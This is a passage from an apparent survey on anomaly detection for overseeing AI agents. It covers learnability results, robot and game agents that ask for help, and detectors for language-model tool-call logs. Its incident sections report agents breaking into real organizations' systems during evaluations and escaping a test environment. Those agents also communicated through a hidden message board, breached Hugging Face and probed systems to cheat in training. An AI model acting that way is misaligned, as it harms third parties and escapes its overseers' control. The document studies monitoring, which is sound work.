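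Even when normal and foreign inputs don't overlap, a detector can't always learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, a long enough log contains every normal one, so anything new must be foreign. The number of possible sequences of twelve calls to 20 tools is finite, but it is about 4 × 10¹⁵.

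In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) looked for assumptions that make the problem solvable. They distinguish two kinds of success. In the weaker kind, the algorithm eventually succeeds but may need far more data for some distributions than for others. In the stronger kind, one can state in advance how much data will be enough.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Eventual success | Amount of data known in advance |
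|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance between normal and foreign data | Yes | Yes, if the extent of normal data has a known limit |
| A smooth density for the normal or the foreign data | Yes | Yes, if the extent of normal data has a known limit |
| Normal data with a density on a convex region | Yes | No |

Their basic algorithm accepts a point as normal only if no combination of distributions that fits the log could put foreign data there. If foreign data are always more than a distance τ from normal data, the algorithm accepts the points within τ of a logged point, which form the refund manager's union of discs with radius τ. These discs never cover a bad run, and the rate of false alarms falls toward zero as the log grows.

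The manager chose a radius of 1.5 to get the desired number of false alarms. To guarantee detection, the manager would have to know that every bad request is more than 1.5 units from every normal one. A fraudulent $45 refund after six calls is at a distance of zero from an honest $45 refund after six calls. For an agent built on a language model, even the weaker assumption that bad and normal behavior don't overlap is strictly false, because the model gives nearly every output a nonzero probability. The assumption can hold approximately if the agent's ordinary work almost never produces anything like the bad runs.

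Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data have favorable properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Four meanings of "unusual"

People who want an alarm for unusual behavior may have any of four things in mind:

- Behavior is rare if it has a low density under the baseline distribution P. This is what the alarm measures.
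- A situation is unfamiliar to the agent if it differs from what the agent met in training.
- A task is beyond the agent's competence if the agent is likely to get it wrong.
- An action is harmful if its consequences are bad enough to justify a review.

These often occur together, but not always. The shop's log may contain no messages in Welsh, even though the underlying model was trained on plenty of Welsh text. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun moved skillfully through new levels but ran past a coin that researchers had moved from its usual place. An agent's uncertainty also does not reliably indicate that its input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that image classifiers were often unsure about ordinary test images that showed several objects. The classifiers were also at least as sure about pictures of stripes, which belonged to none of their classes, as about normal images.

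The table applies the four meanings to the refund agent.

| Case | Rare | Unfamiliar | Beyond its competence | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It approves frauds that look ordinary | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It handles a new product line well | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| It slowly becomes careless while the manager refits the region | No | No | No | Yes |
| It repeats a fault that is already in the logs | No | No | Yes | Yes |

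An alarm based on rarity gets all four cases wrong.

### Harm that looks ordinary

The manager may be able to make an ordinary-looking fraud stand out by recording more about each claim. Two honest $45 claims and two fraudulent ones look the same by number of calls and dollar amount, but the fraudulent ones may come from an account that has made nine claims this month. However, the manager would have to guess how the fraud works before thinking to count claims per account.

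Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes real cases of this kind. Anthropic was testing its Claude models on exercises that required breaking into a machine and retrieving hidden text. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In six runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. These break-ins were harmful because the machines belonged to real organizations. But logs of normal runs would also have been full of break-ins, since breaking into machines was the purpose of the exercise.

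Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing 141,006 past runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own; no alarm had revealed them. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Still, parts of these runs were probably rare. One model scanned about 9,000 targets. Another needed an email account to publish a malicious software package, so it tried to get a phone number and the money to pay for it. An alarm on the agents' behavior might have caught both.

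A single harmful step can be even harder to spot. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Submitting forms is an everyday action for an agent that uses the web. (The company says that the cases it has identified had minimal impact.)

### Unusual behavior that does no harm

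Suppose the shop starts selling bicycles. One arrives with a cracked frame, and the agent correctly refunds $600 after five calls. Nothing in the log resembles this, so the alarm goes off. If 5% of requests concern bicycles, alarms rise from 1% to about 6% of requests, and nearly all the extra alarms are false.

The first few alarms about bicycle refunds are useful because the manager probably wants to see how the agent handles a new product. After that, the manager can add the reviewed refunds to the log and refit the region of normal behavior. But the new region can also include fraudulent bicycle refunds, which the alarm would previously have caught.

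Li and colleagues point out that many users would rather have a system that handles mild changes than one that flags them. Overseers of agents face the same choice. The more capable an agent is at new tasks, the more often its rare behavior will be fine, and the lower the precision of an alarm for rare behavior.

### Gradual change while the region is refitted

Refitting the alarm's threshold every month can hide a slow decline for years. Suppose each run's carelessness score is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises by 0.1 each month. The manager sets the threshold so that 1% of last month's runs exceed it, and about 1.3% of this month's runs exceed it. With 999 calibration runs, chance alone often produces a difference of that size. After two years, the refitted alarm still goes off for 1.3% of runs, while an alarm with the original threshold would go off for 53%.

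The manager can therefore keep the original region alongside the refitted one and have someone read a sample of the runs that only the original flags. Those runs will include the bicycle refunds, so the reader has to judge each run against the shop's rules and not just note that it is new.

Even if the estimate of normal behavior is never refitted, counting alarms may not reveal that behavior is getting worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during the training of one of its models, partly because training rewarded them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the same incident, the overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed fairly constant while the more serious kind rose sharply, so an overseer who tracked only the total would have seen little change.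 OpenAI found both trends afterwards, by searching records of the models' reasoning for behavior it already knew about.

### Faults already in the logs

The harm from a fault in the baseline logs depends on whether the fault repeats. Suppose the agent has misread the shop's rules and, in 100 of the 5,000 logged requests, refunds a $12 delivery charge that it should keep, always with the same five calls. These 100 runs are all at one point, so including them adds nothing to the region's volume. The smallest region that holds 99% of the runs will therefore include them and leave out scattered legitimate runs instead. The same would be true of only ten such runs. With the manager's discs, one such run is enough, because its disc covers every later run like it.

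If the 100 runs contained 100 unrelated mistakes scattered over the space, many would fall outside the region. Contamination therefore does the most damage when the faults are systematic, and systematic faults also cost the shop the most over time.

The remedy is to read part of the log before using it. If 2% of runs contain the fault, a random sample of 150 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.2% do, the sample must be about 1,500 runs for the same chance. The reader also has to recognize the fault, and will miss it if they misunderstand the rules in the same way as the agent.

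### The case for the alarm

Defenders of anomaly detection can accept all this and still argue that serious harm usually requires unusual means. An agent that wants to take a large sum from the shop has to pay out an unusual amount, make an unusual number of payments or use an unusual account. The overseer can make this more likely by limiting what the agent can do in its normal work. If refunds above $500 need a second approval, stealing $50,000 takes at least 100 refunds or a way around the limit, and either would stand out if the overseer records it. So the fifth premise depends partly on how the company designs the agent's permissions.

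Another argument for an alarm based on normal behavior is that it can catch departures that the writer of a fixed rule did not foresee. The OpenAI incident gives this argument some support. In the summer of 2026, agents in the company's security evaluations escaped their isolated test environment, communicated through an improvised message board inside a software repository, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls on July 19, and the resulting investigation led the company to the break-in within a day.

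Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion from its side. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly-detection system that uses language models to sort through security data, and says that a correlation between several signals exposed the attack. Both companies were monitoring computer systems, not comparing an agent's trajectories with a normal region, so the incident is stronger evidence for anomaly detection in general than for this method.

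The alarm at OpenAI also came late. The company had noticed the unusual behavior weeks earlier but hadn't recognized how serious it was. The first entry on the message board dates from May 12, 68 days before the alarm, and the agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's servers since July 11. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded some early signals could have led to a faster response.

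Rules work well once somebody knows what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first review missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This simple filter selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then read. The scan found all four known incidents and no others as serious. But the company designed the filter after learning about the open connection, about eight months after the January break-in. An overseer can use both an anomaly alarm for problems nobody has thought of and a rule for each known problem.

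### Adding an estimate of the stakes

Since rarity and harm are different things, an overseer can estimate them separately. A review is worth its cost if

Pr(bad | x) × L(x) > c

where L(x) is the loss if the run x is bad and the reviewer doesn't stop it, and c is the cost of a review. If a review costs $5, a $45 refund is worth reviewing when the chance that it is bad exceeds 11%. For a $400 refund, 1.25% is enough. Unusualness bears only on the first factor, and even there it is an imperfect guide.

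Suppose the manager can review 100 false alarms per 10,000 normal requests, of which 200 are for refunds above $300. If large and small refunds have similar scores, a single threshold flags about 1% of each. The manager could instead flag the strangest 25% of the large refunds and the strangest 0.5% of the others, for 50 + 49 = 99 false alarms. A large refund is then 50 times as likely to be flagged as a small one, for about the same amount of work. Calibrating each group's threshold on that group's past runs preserves the conformal guarantee within the group.

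Some systems already escalate according to stakes. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents that check medical cases for safety. Each agent rates the risk from low to critical, gives its confidence in that rating from 0 to 1, and recommends whether to escalate. Requests for human review often came when agents were highly confident in their ratings. In most of the requests where confidence was above 0.90, the system had rated the risk as high or critical.

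An alarm that went off only when the agents were unsure would have missed these cases. But the confidence refers to the risk rating, so a confident agent may simply be sure that the case is dangerous, which makes the result less surprising. The result also shows only when the system asked for help, not whether help was needed.

The agent under review should not estimate the stakes itself. In Anthropic's break-ins, Claude mostly believed that its targets were simulated, so it would probably have rated the stakes close to zero. The refund agent's manager can read the amount from the payment call, whatever the agent believes about the customer. For actions without a price, such as deleting a file or sending an email, somebody has to decide in advance which are dangerous. This has the same weakness as fixed rules, although a list of dangerous actions is shorter and easier to write than a list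 of everything that could go wrong.

Judging each case by its own stakes also misses small losses that add up. A thousand fraudulent $45 refunds cost the shop $45,000, but each one is ordinary and small. To find these, the manager can review some runs at random. Reviewing 1% of all runs gives a detection rate of 1% whatever Q is, which is too low to reliably catch a single fraud but adequate for discovering a common one. Random reviews also provide the information about Q that normal logs lack. If they turn up ten bad runs and the alarm had flagged two of them, the alarm's estimated detection rate is 20%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

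## Game-playing and robot agents that ask for help

Most of the tests described so far scored a detector on recorded data. In some experiments, the detector instead decides when a working agent gets help or when someone should stop it. Its requests then have to help more than the same number made at random moments, and come early enough to matter.

### A robot that asks about unfamiliar states

SHIV, a system from 2016, used a one-class support vector machine to decide when a learning robot should ask its supervisor for help. *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018) describes it in full. The robot learns by imitation, fitting a policy to the supervisor's examples. Small errors then carry it into states the supervisor never showed it, where it makes larger errors. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by running the robot's current policy, asking the supervisor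 for the right action in every state the robot visited, and retraining. Each round can require hundreds of questions.

SHIV queries the supervisor only in risky states. It fits one region to the logged states where the policy's action matches the supervisor's and another to the states where it doesn't. A new state counts as safe if it lies inside the first region and outside the second. Unlike a one-class detector, SHIV also learns from examples of mistakes, which the supervisor's answers label.

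In a driving simulator, the robot received a picture of the road as a list of about 28,000 numbers. Over 40 random tracks, it learned to drive about as well as its supervisor while asking 71% fewer questions than DAgger. In a simulated grasping task with a human supervisor, it asked 64% fewer.

The results depended on the kernel width σ, which sets how far the safe region extends around each logged state. With σ = 1, SHIV queried the supervisor, a planning program, on 4,122 states, and the trained car left the track 5.8 times. With σ = 200, the number of queried states fell to 1,524, and the car left the track 6.1 times. With σ = 350, it fell to 521, but the car left the track 13.2 times. The supervisor left the track 5.4 times on average.

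Laskey argues that a policy's confidence is a poor guide in unfamiliar states because it comes from the old training data. On 50 tracks, the one-class machine missed fewer risky states than either the policy's confidence or a committee of three policies that asked for help whenever they disagreed. Adding the second region reduced the misses further. But this comparison counts only misses, so it favors methods that ask for help more often.

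A few thousand examples can't locate a boundary precisely in 28,000 dimensions, but SHIV can work with a rough one. The supervisor answers questions after the drive and never controls the car, so a missed state means one less training example, and an unnecessary question takes a little of the supervisor's time. The 71% saving in questions is relative to asking about every state. Asking about a random 29% of states would save just as many, and the comparisons don't include a car trained that way.

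Even a well-timed question may get a poor answer. In another of Laskey's experiments, people taught a robot to separate a cluster of objects. Robots that learned from corrections made after the fact succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for robots that learned from live demonstrations. Five participants then tried to reproduce their own live controls using the correction screen. The correlation between the two sets of controls was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for movement. A reviewer who reads a trajectory afterwards may have similar trouble saying what the agent should have done.

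A later system, *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), considers risk as well as novelty when deciding whether to ask for help. Its tests included one person supervising three simulated robots at once, which is closer to overseeing many agents.

### The misplaced coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could correct an agent that had learned the wrong goal. They used the video game CoinRun. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent earned 10 points for reaching it and nothing otherwise, so "collect the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. The test levels put the coin in random places, where an agent that has learned to run right can run past it, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

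A second agent, trained on the test levels, stood in for the supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, this expert chose the action for that one step. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 test levels and compared average rewards when the methods asked for help equally often. They set the thresholds for asking using data from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below the 20th percentile of the values seen in training.

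The first experiments used five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action. All five did better than no help, and none was clearly best. But the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. With the 20th-percentile threshold, the agent also asked on about 20% of steps in the test levels, as it would have in training, so an overseer who tracked only the number of requests would have seen no sign that the levels had changed.

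The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from the center of the training data in a learned space. They applied it to the raw image and, separately, to features from the next-to-last layer of the agent's network. The version using the agent's features did clearly better than the uncertainty measures, but the raw-image version was only barely better. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin covers too few pixels in the raw image to stand out from the varied backgrounds and monsters.

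However, an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the uncertainty measures and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD on the internal features spread its requests throughout the level, but the researchers found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin. Like random asking, it probably helped because the expert sometimes took over before the agent had passed the coin.

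Random asking can work so well because an agent may have several useful moments to ask. Suppose the agent spends ten steps near the coin, and one step of expert control in that window is enough to collect it. Asking on a random 10% of steps then succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while a detector that asks only at the wall never succeeds. Random asking is much less effective when there is only one useful moment to ask, such as just before the refund agent pays.

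To find out how much better a rule for asking could be, the researchers trained two more policies on the test levels. At each step, these policies chose whether the agent or the expert would act, and learned from the resulting rewards. An overseer couldn't do this in practice, because it requires training on situations the agent has yet to meet. Both policies did far better than all the other methods, and also did better than the expert playing alone.

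| What the policy received | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The policy given the raw image learned to ask only about the coin. The policy given the agent's features asked more than twice as often when the coin was absent, and mostly near ledges. Many of the coins were on ledges, so handing control to the expert there was a good strategy even for a policy with no information about the coin.

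Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't encode the coin. In training, running right always led to the reward, so the agent didn't need to represent the coin separately. If this conclusion is correct, no detector that uses only those features can respond to the coin.

The evidence is indirect. The features might contain weak information about the coin that the policy never learned to use because ledges were an easier cue. Earlier layers of the network might also retain information about the coin even if later ones discard it. Training a classifier to predict the coin's position from each layer would be a more direct test.

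Neither representation suited the detector. The raw image buries the coin in harmless variation, and the agent's features apparently leave it out.

### Nineteen environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended this work from one game to a benchmark called YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control") in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. They report results for three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. In each environment, a novice agent masters the training tasks and then faces different ones, and a rule decides at every step whether the novice or an expert acts. The team compared 23 methods of finding such a rule, and trained and tested more than 2,600 rules.

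For each step the expert takes, this benchmark subtracts a penalty of α times the average reward that the expert earns per step. With α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert earns about zero. The final score combines results over a range of α because users would value an expert's time differently.

The rules have to be set without access to the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the setup on the training tasks, using the real novice as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the novice, and choose the threshold that works best there. Thresholds chosen under the real test conditions were hardly better in most environments, with the exception of CoinRun.

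No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. If each environment's winner were drawn at random, we would expect about one of the 23 methods to win three or more, so the most successful methods may have been lucky. Asking for help at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

Confidence measures computed from the novice's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. This is the opposite of the CoinRun result, where Deep SVDD did better, and it conflicts with Laskey's argument against relying on a policy's confidence.

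The comparison may be unfair to Deep SVDD, because the team used the software's default settings. The candidate thresholds for the confidence measures were percentiles of the observed scores, but those for Deep SVDD were evenly spaced between the lowest and highest scores, so a few extreme scores could leave hardly any candidates in the range where most scores lie. The paper's appendix also says the detector asks for help when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which contradicts the main text. This is probably a writing error, but a program that worked that way would ask for help in the most familiar situations.

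The team also trained rules by reinforcement learning on the test tasks, as in the CoinRun study. These rules did substantially better than the ordinary methods in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues think the main problem with the ordinary methods is that they can only compare one score with one threshold. In 15 environments, the trained rules did better with raw observations than with only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The problem in CoinRun may therefore be common. An agent that learns only to act doesn't seem to keep much usable information about when it needs help.

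### Learning from successful robot runs

Researchers who monitor robots report more encouraging results. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. It computes an anomaly score at every step and compares it with a conformal threshold that changes during the run. The robots' tasks include placing a nut on a rod, passing a hammer from one arm to the other, and folding a towel. Their observations each contain 274 to 6,732 numbers.

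The researchers compared nine scores. The most consistent one used a neural network that learns to turn ordinary observations into Gaussian noise. If the network turns a new observation into a value much farther from zero than such noise would be, the observation is probably unusual.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean catching 57% of failures with false alarms on 5% of successful runs, or catching 87% with false alarms on 35%. An overseer would have to choose a score in advance, so would probably do somewhat worse than these averages.

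The alarms often coincided with visible mistakes, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper or the arms dropping the hammer. On average, the fastest detectors raised the alarm before a successful run would have finished. An older method called STAC, which checks whether a robot's successive plans agree, was much slower. On the nut task, successful runs took an average of 151 steps, and STAC's alarms came at step 352.

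When conditions changed, FAIL-Detect raised many more false alarms with most scores if it kept the thresholds from the usual conditions. In some cases, nearly every run set off the alarm. In one test of changed conditions, the towel started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successful runs in these conditions were slow or jerky, so a reviewer might have wanted to see them anyway. They also tried setting thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions, but an overseer would have those runs only after the change.

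### Telling novelty from failure

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to reduce false alarms of this kind. Their system, FIPER, raises an alarm only when a series of observations is unfamiliar and the robot is also uncertain about what to do. It measures this uncertainty by sampling many possible plans from the robot's policy and calculating how widely they scatter. A robot that has learned three good ways to pick up a cup will produce three tight clusters of plans, which FIPER counts as less uncertain than plans scattered everywhere.

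FIPER adds up each signal over the most recent steps, so one odd moment is less likely to trigger an alarm. Its tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table gives averages over the five tasks. The last column shows time as a share of the longest permitted run.

| Alarm rule | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm |
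|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, separate threshold for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signs, threshold calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either sign, separate threshold for each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring both signs prevents many false alarms, because many successful runs show one of them at some point. Because of its threshold, the first rule catches more failures than the second and catches them earlier, but it also flags twice as many successful runs. If one run in ten fails, only 22% of the first rule's alarms and 33% of the second's would be real.

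These false-alarm rates are well above the targets of 1% to 10%. The first rule's target applies only to single steps. The second rule's target covers the whole run, but the tests included objects with new sizes and positions, so the new runs were not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs to train the novelty score and to set its threshold. A score tends to be lower on the runs it was trained on, which makes the threshold too strict for new ones.

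Results varied greatly between tasks. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 96% when a robot pushed a chair into place but 66% when one sorted blocks into boxes. The best score from FAIL-Detect had a balanced accuracy of 92% on the chair task but 55%, barely better than chance, on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

Monitors appear to work much better when they learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. In one test in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor trained on both caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, a median of 10 steps after the failure began. The tasks were different from FIPER's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. On a real robot, with only about 20 runs to learn from, the best monitor had an AUROC of 0.84 and flagged 13% of successful runs.

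### A clock as a failure detector

Most of these studies count an alarm at any step of a failed run as a true positive, a rule that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states explicitly. But a successful run usually ends when the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until time runs out. A failed run therefore gives the detector more chances to raise an alarm, and its length alone may reveal that it has failed.

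Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, measured this effect with a clock that uses no camera, sensor or data on the robot's actions. It raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than nearly all the successful calibration runs. They calibrated and scored the clock with FIPER's own procedure and compared it with FIPER.

The comparison includes Römer and colleagues' time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for later detections. An alarm halfway through the longest permitted run gets half the credit of an immediate one. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.50, as does one that raises an alarm at the first step of every run.

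| Task | Clock, balanced accuracy | FIPER, balanced accuracy | Clock, time-weighted | FIPER, time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| PushT | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Folding a rope | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Pushing a chair | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

On four of the five tasks, the clock matched or beat FIPER in balanced accuracy. On PushT, every failed run lasted until the 38-step limit, so the clock caught all the failures and raised few false alarms. But the time-weighted scores show that its alarms usually came too late to be much use. FIPER scored higher on all five tasks by this measure, though its lead was clear only for stacking blocks and folding the rope.

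Li and colleagues also tested FIPER on runs that were still going after a quarter of the permitted time, counting only alarms raised by then. All these runs have lasted equally long at that point, so an alarm based only on elapsed time cannot exceed 0.50 balanced accuracy. FIPER scored 0.55 for sorting, 0.60 for stacking, 0.53 for PushT and 0.67 for the rope. Too few chair runs remained to assess that task. FIPER detects something besides elapsed time on some tasks, but its early warnings are weak.

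In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, only the stopping rule changed. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.50 when every run lasted the same time and 0.965 when successful runs stopped at success.

Li and colleagues did not audit FAIL-Detect, but its results could have the same weakness. FAIL-Detect also counts an alarm at any step as a detection, and failed runs could last far longer than successful ones, since STAC raised an alarm at step 352 on a task that normally takes 151 steps.

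They also tested how much the camera adds to a monitor that already has the time, the robot's position and its actions. Over 1,248 runs, adding the camera raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain. Xu and colleagues had similarly noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

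A timer is still a reasonable way to alert an overseer, since a robot that has taken twice as long as usual has probably failed. It requires no machine learning, but a complicated detector should be able to outperform it.

### Why the results differ

A robot that drops a hammer fails at the task it learned, and the hammer on the floor produces observations absent from its successful runs. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, fails while doing exactly what it learned to do. It runs and jumps as skillfully as in training, and the only unusual thing is the coin, a small object that its features apparently omit. For the refund agent, a broken order database would be like the first failure, and a well-prepared fraud would be like the second.

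The robots' normal behavior also varies less than the CoinRun agent's. FAIL-Detect and FIPER each monitor a robot that repeats one task in much the same scene, so a departure from the usual pattern is fairly likely to mean trouble. CoinRun generates a new level each time, with different backgrounds, monsters and ledges. Most of what is new to the agent is harmless, and a detector has to distinguish the misplaced coin from all of it.

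Some of the difference comes from how researchers measure success. The uncertain CoinRun agent asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. The robot studies usually count an alarm at any point in a failed run as a successful detection, so many of those requests would have qualified. Trinh and colleagues counted the coins the agent collected, so late requests didn't improve its score. The robot detectors might look less impressive if researchers measured how many failures their alarms prevented.

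Failures also indirectly helped the robot detectors somewhat. Römer and colleagues trained FIPER only on successful runs, but they chose the settings, such as how many recent steps to add up, that gave the best time-weighted accuracy on the test runs, which included failures. When Li and colleagues chose the settings on one half of the test runs and scored FIPER on the other half, its time-weighted accuracy fell by an average of 0.04, and by 0.15 on the rope task. An overseer with no failed runs would have to choose the settings some other way, and might get even lower accuracy.

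## Language-model agents and their tool-call records

A language-model agent's log contains tool names, arguments, responses and the text the agent writes between tool calls. The overseer has to turn all of this into numbers before fitting a region of normal behavior to it. Robots and game-playing agents take in images and sensor readings, which are already numbers.

### What each representation discards

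The refund agent might look up an order, check the rules, ask for a photograph and pay $45 to the customer in one run, then follow the same steps but pay a stranger in another. Whether an alarm could tell these runs apart depends on how the overseer represents them.

| Representation | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, in order | The workflow | All arguments and responses, including who received the money |
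| An embedding of each step | The approximate meaning of each call and response | Exact values, since two account numbers have similar embeddings |
| The average of the step embeddings | The general subject of the run | The order of the steps, and most of the effect of any single step |
| An execution graph | Which step passed data or work to which other step | Anything missing from the labels on the steps |
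| The model's internal states | Some of what the model computed as it chose each action | A readable reason for the score |

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the content of tool calls helps a classifier detect attacks. The main test used RAS-Eval, a security benchmark in which attackers alter the arguments of an agent's tool calls, the responses, or both. A classifier that saw only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.92 with embeddings of the arguments and responses. Most of the attacks changed the content of the calls rather than the choice of tools.

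These classifiers learned from labeled attacks. If they can hardly find the attacks from tool names, a one-class detector, which learns only from normal behavior, is unlikely to find them either.

Embeddings can also miss changes to a tool call's arguments. The classifier caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses and 82% of those that altered only responses, but just 37% of those that altered only arguments. Replacing one file path or identifier with another barely changes the embedding, even if it sends a payment to the wrong account.

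The links in the graph added little. Decision-tree methods that received only the averages and maxima of the step embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.975, better than any of the graph networks.

Some of this success may come from classifiers recognizing a language model's style, since all the attacked sessions came from one model and the normal ones from eight. Zavrak also found that the AUROC of the classifier without content rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when training and test sessions shared the same tasks, because it had memorized which tools go with which tasks.

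### Averaged steps and inserted mistakes

*Trajectory Guard* tested standard one-class detectors on agents' plans. The training set contained 5,752 good trajectories, some written as plain commands and some as structured tool calls. GPT-5 created anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into good trajectories set aside for testing. In one example, it added the step "Search for new applications to download" to a trajectory for changing a family's telephone plan. The test set had 836 of these anomalies and 1,000 good trajectories.

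The standard detectors received the average of each run's step embeddings. The one-class support vector machine had a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.45, so it caught about 594 of the 836 anomalies and raised about 725 false alarms. It flagged about 73% of the good runs, which means it was no more likely to flag a bad run than a good one.

The same calculation gives approximate false-alarm rates for the other methods. The last row is a rule that flags every run.

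| Method | F1 | Anomalies caught | Good runs flagged (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 0.55 | 71% | 73% |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 70% | 78% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 | 57% | 8% |
| *Trajectory Guard* | 0.92 | 91% | 5% |
| Judge: Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 82% | 17% |
| Judge: DeepSeek v3.2-exp | 0.85 | 94% | 23% |
| Judge: GPT-4o Mini | 0.92 | 97% | 10% |
| Judge: Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.95 | 98% | 6% |
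| Flag everything | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |

Flagging everything has a higher F1 than the support vector machine or the isolation forest. Calibration could reduce the support vector machine's false alarms to 1%, but the detector would then probably catch only about 1% of the anomalies. The autoencoder caught more than half of the anomalies with few false alarms, so its F1, only a little above 0.63, understates its usefulness. It is by far the best of the three standard detectors for an overseer with few reviewers.

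Averaging explains some of the failure. If the steps of a normal run vary independently along some direction with standard deviation σ, the average of n steps has a standard deviation of σ/√n. A wrong step at a distance δ from the others moves the average by δ/n, which is δ/(σ√n) times the average's standard deviation. A wrong step at a distance of 5σ therefore moves the average of a four-step run by 2.5 of the average's standard deviations, but that of a 25-step run by only 1. Runs also differ in subject, which makes the averages vary more and the wrong step even harder to detect.

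The paper's own detector reads the steps in order and compresses the run into 128 numbers. It learns to reconstruct the steps from those numbers and to place each run near the description of its own task and far from those of other tasks. On validation data, F1 was 0.75 with reconstruction alone, 0.82 with task matching alone and 0.92 with both. So part of the improvement over the standard detectors comes from using the user's request, which those detectors did not receive.

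The network learned only from good runs, but its threshold was the one that gave the best F1 on a validation set containing other anomalies from GPT-5, produced by the same method as those in the test set. The result is therefore not purely one-class, and an overseer without examples of anomalous runs couldn't choose the threshold this way.

F1 also falls as runs get longer, from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. A list of 128 numbers can't describe a long run fully, so the network reconstructs even valid long runs badly and raises false alarms. These false alarms are a problem because long runs take people the most time to review.

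The detector also caught 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failures from Who&When, a collection of logs from teams of agents. But neither test included normal runs from the same source. If the detector was reacting to an unfamiliar format or subject, normal runs from those sources would have triggered it too.

### Rules and graphs learned from normal runs

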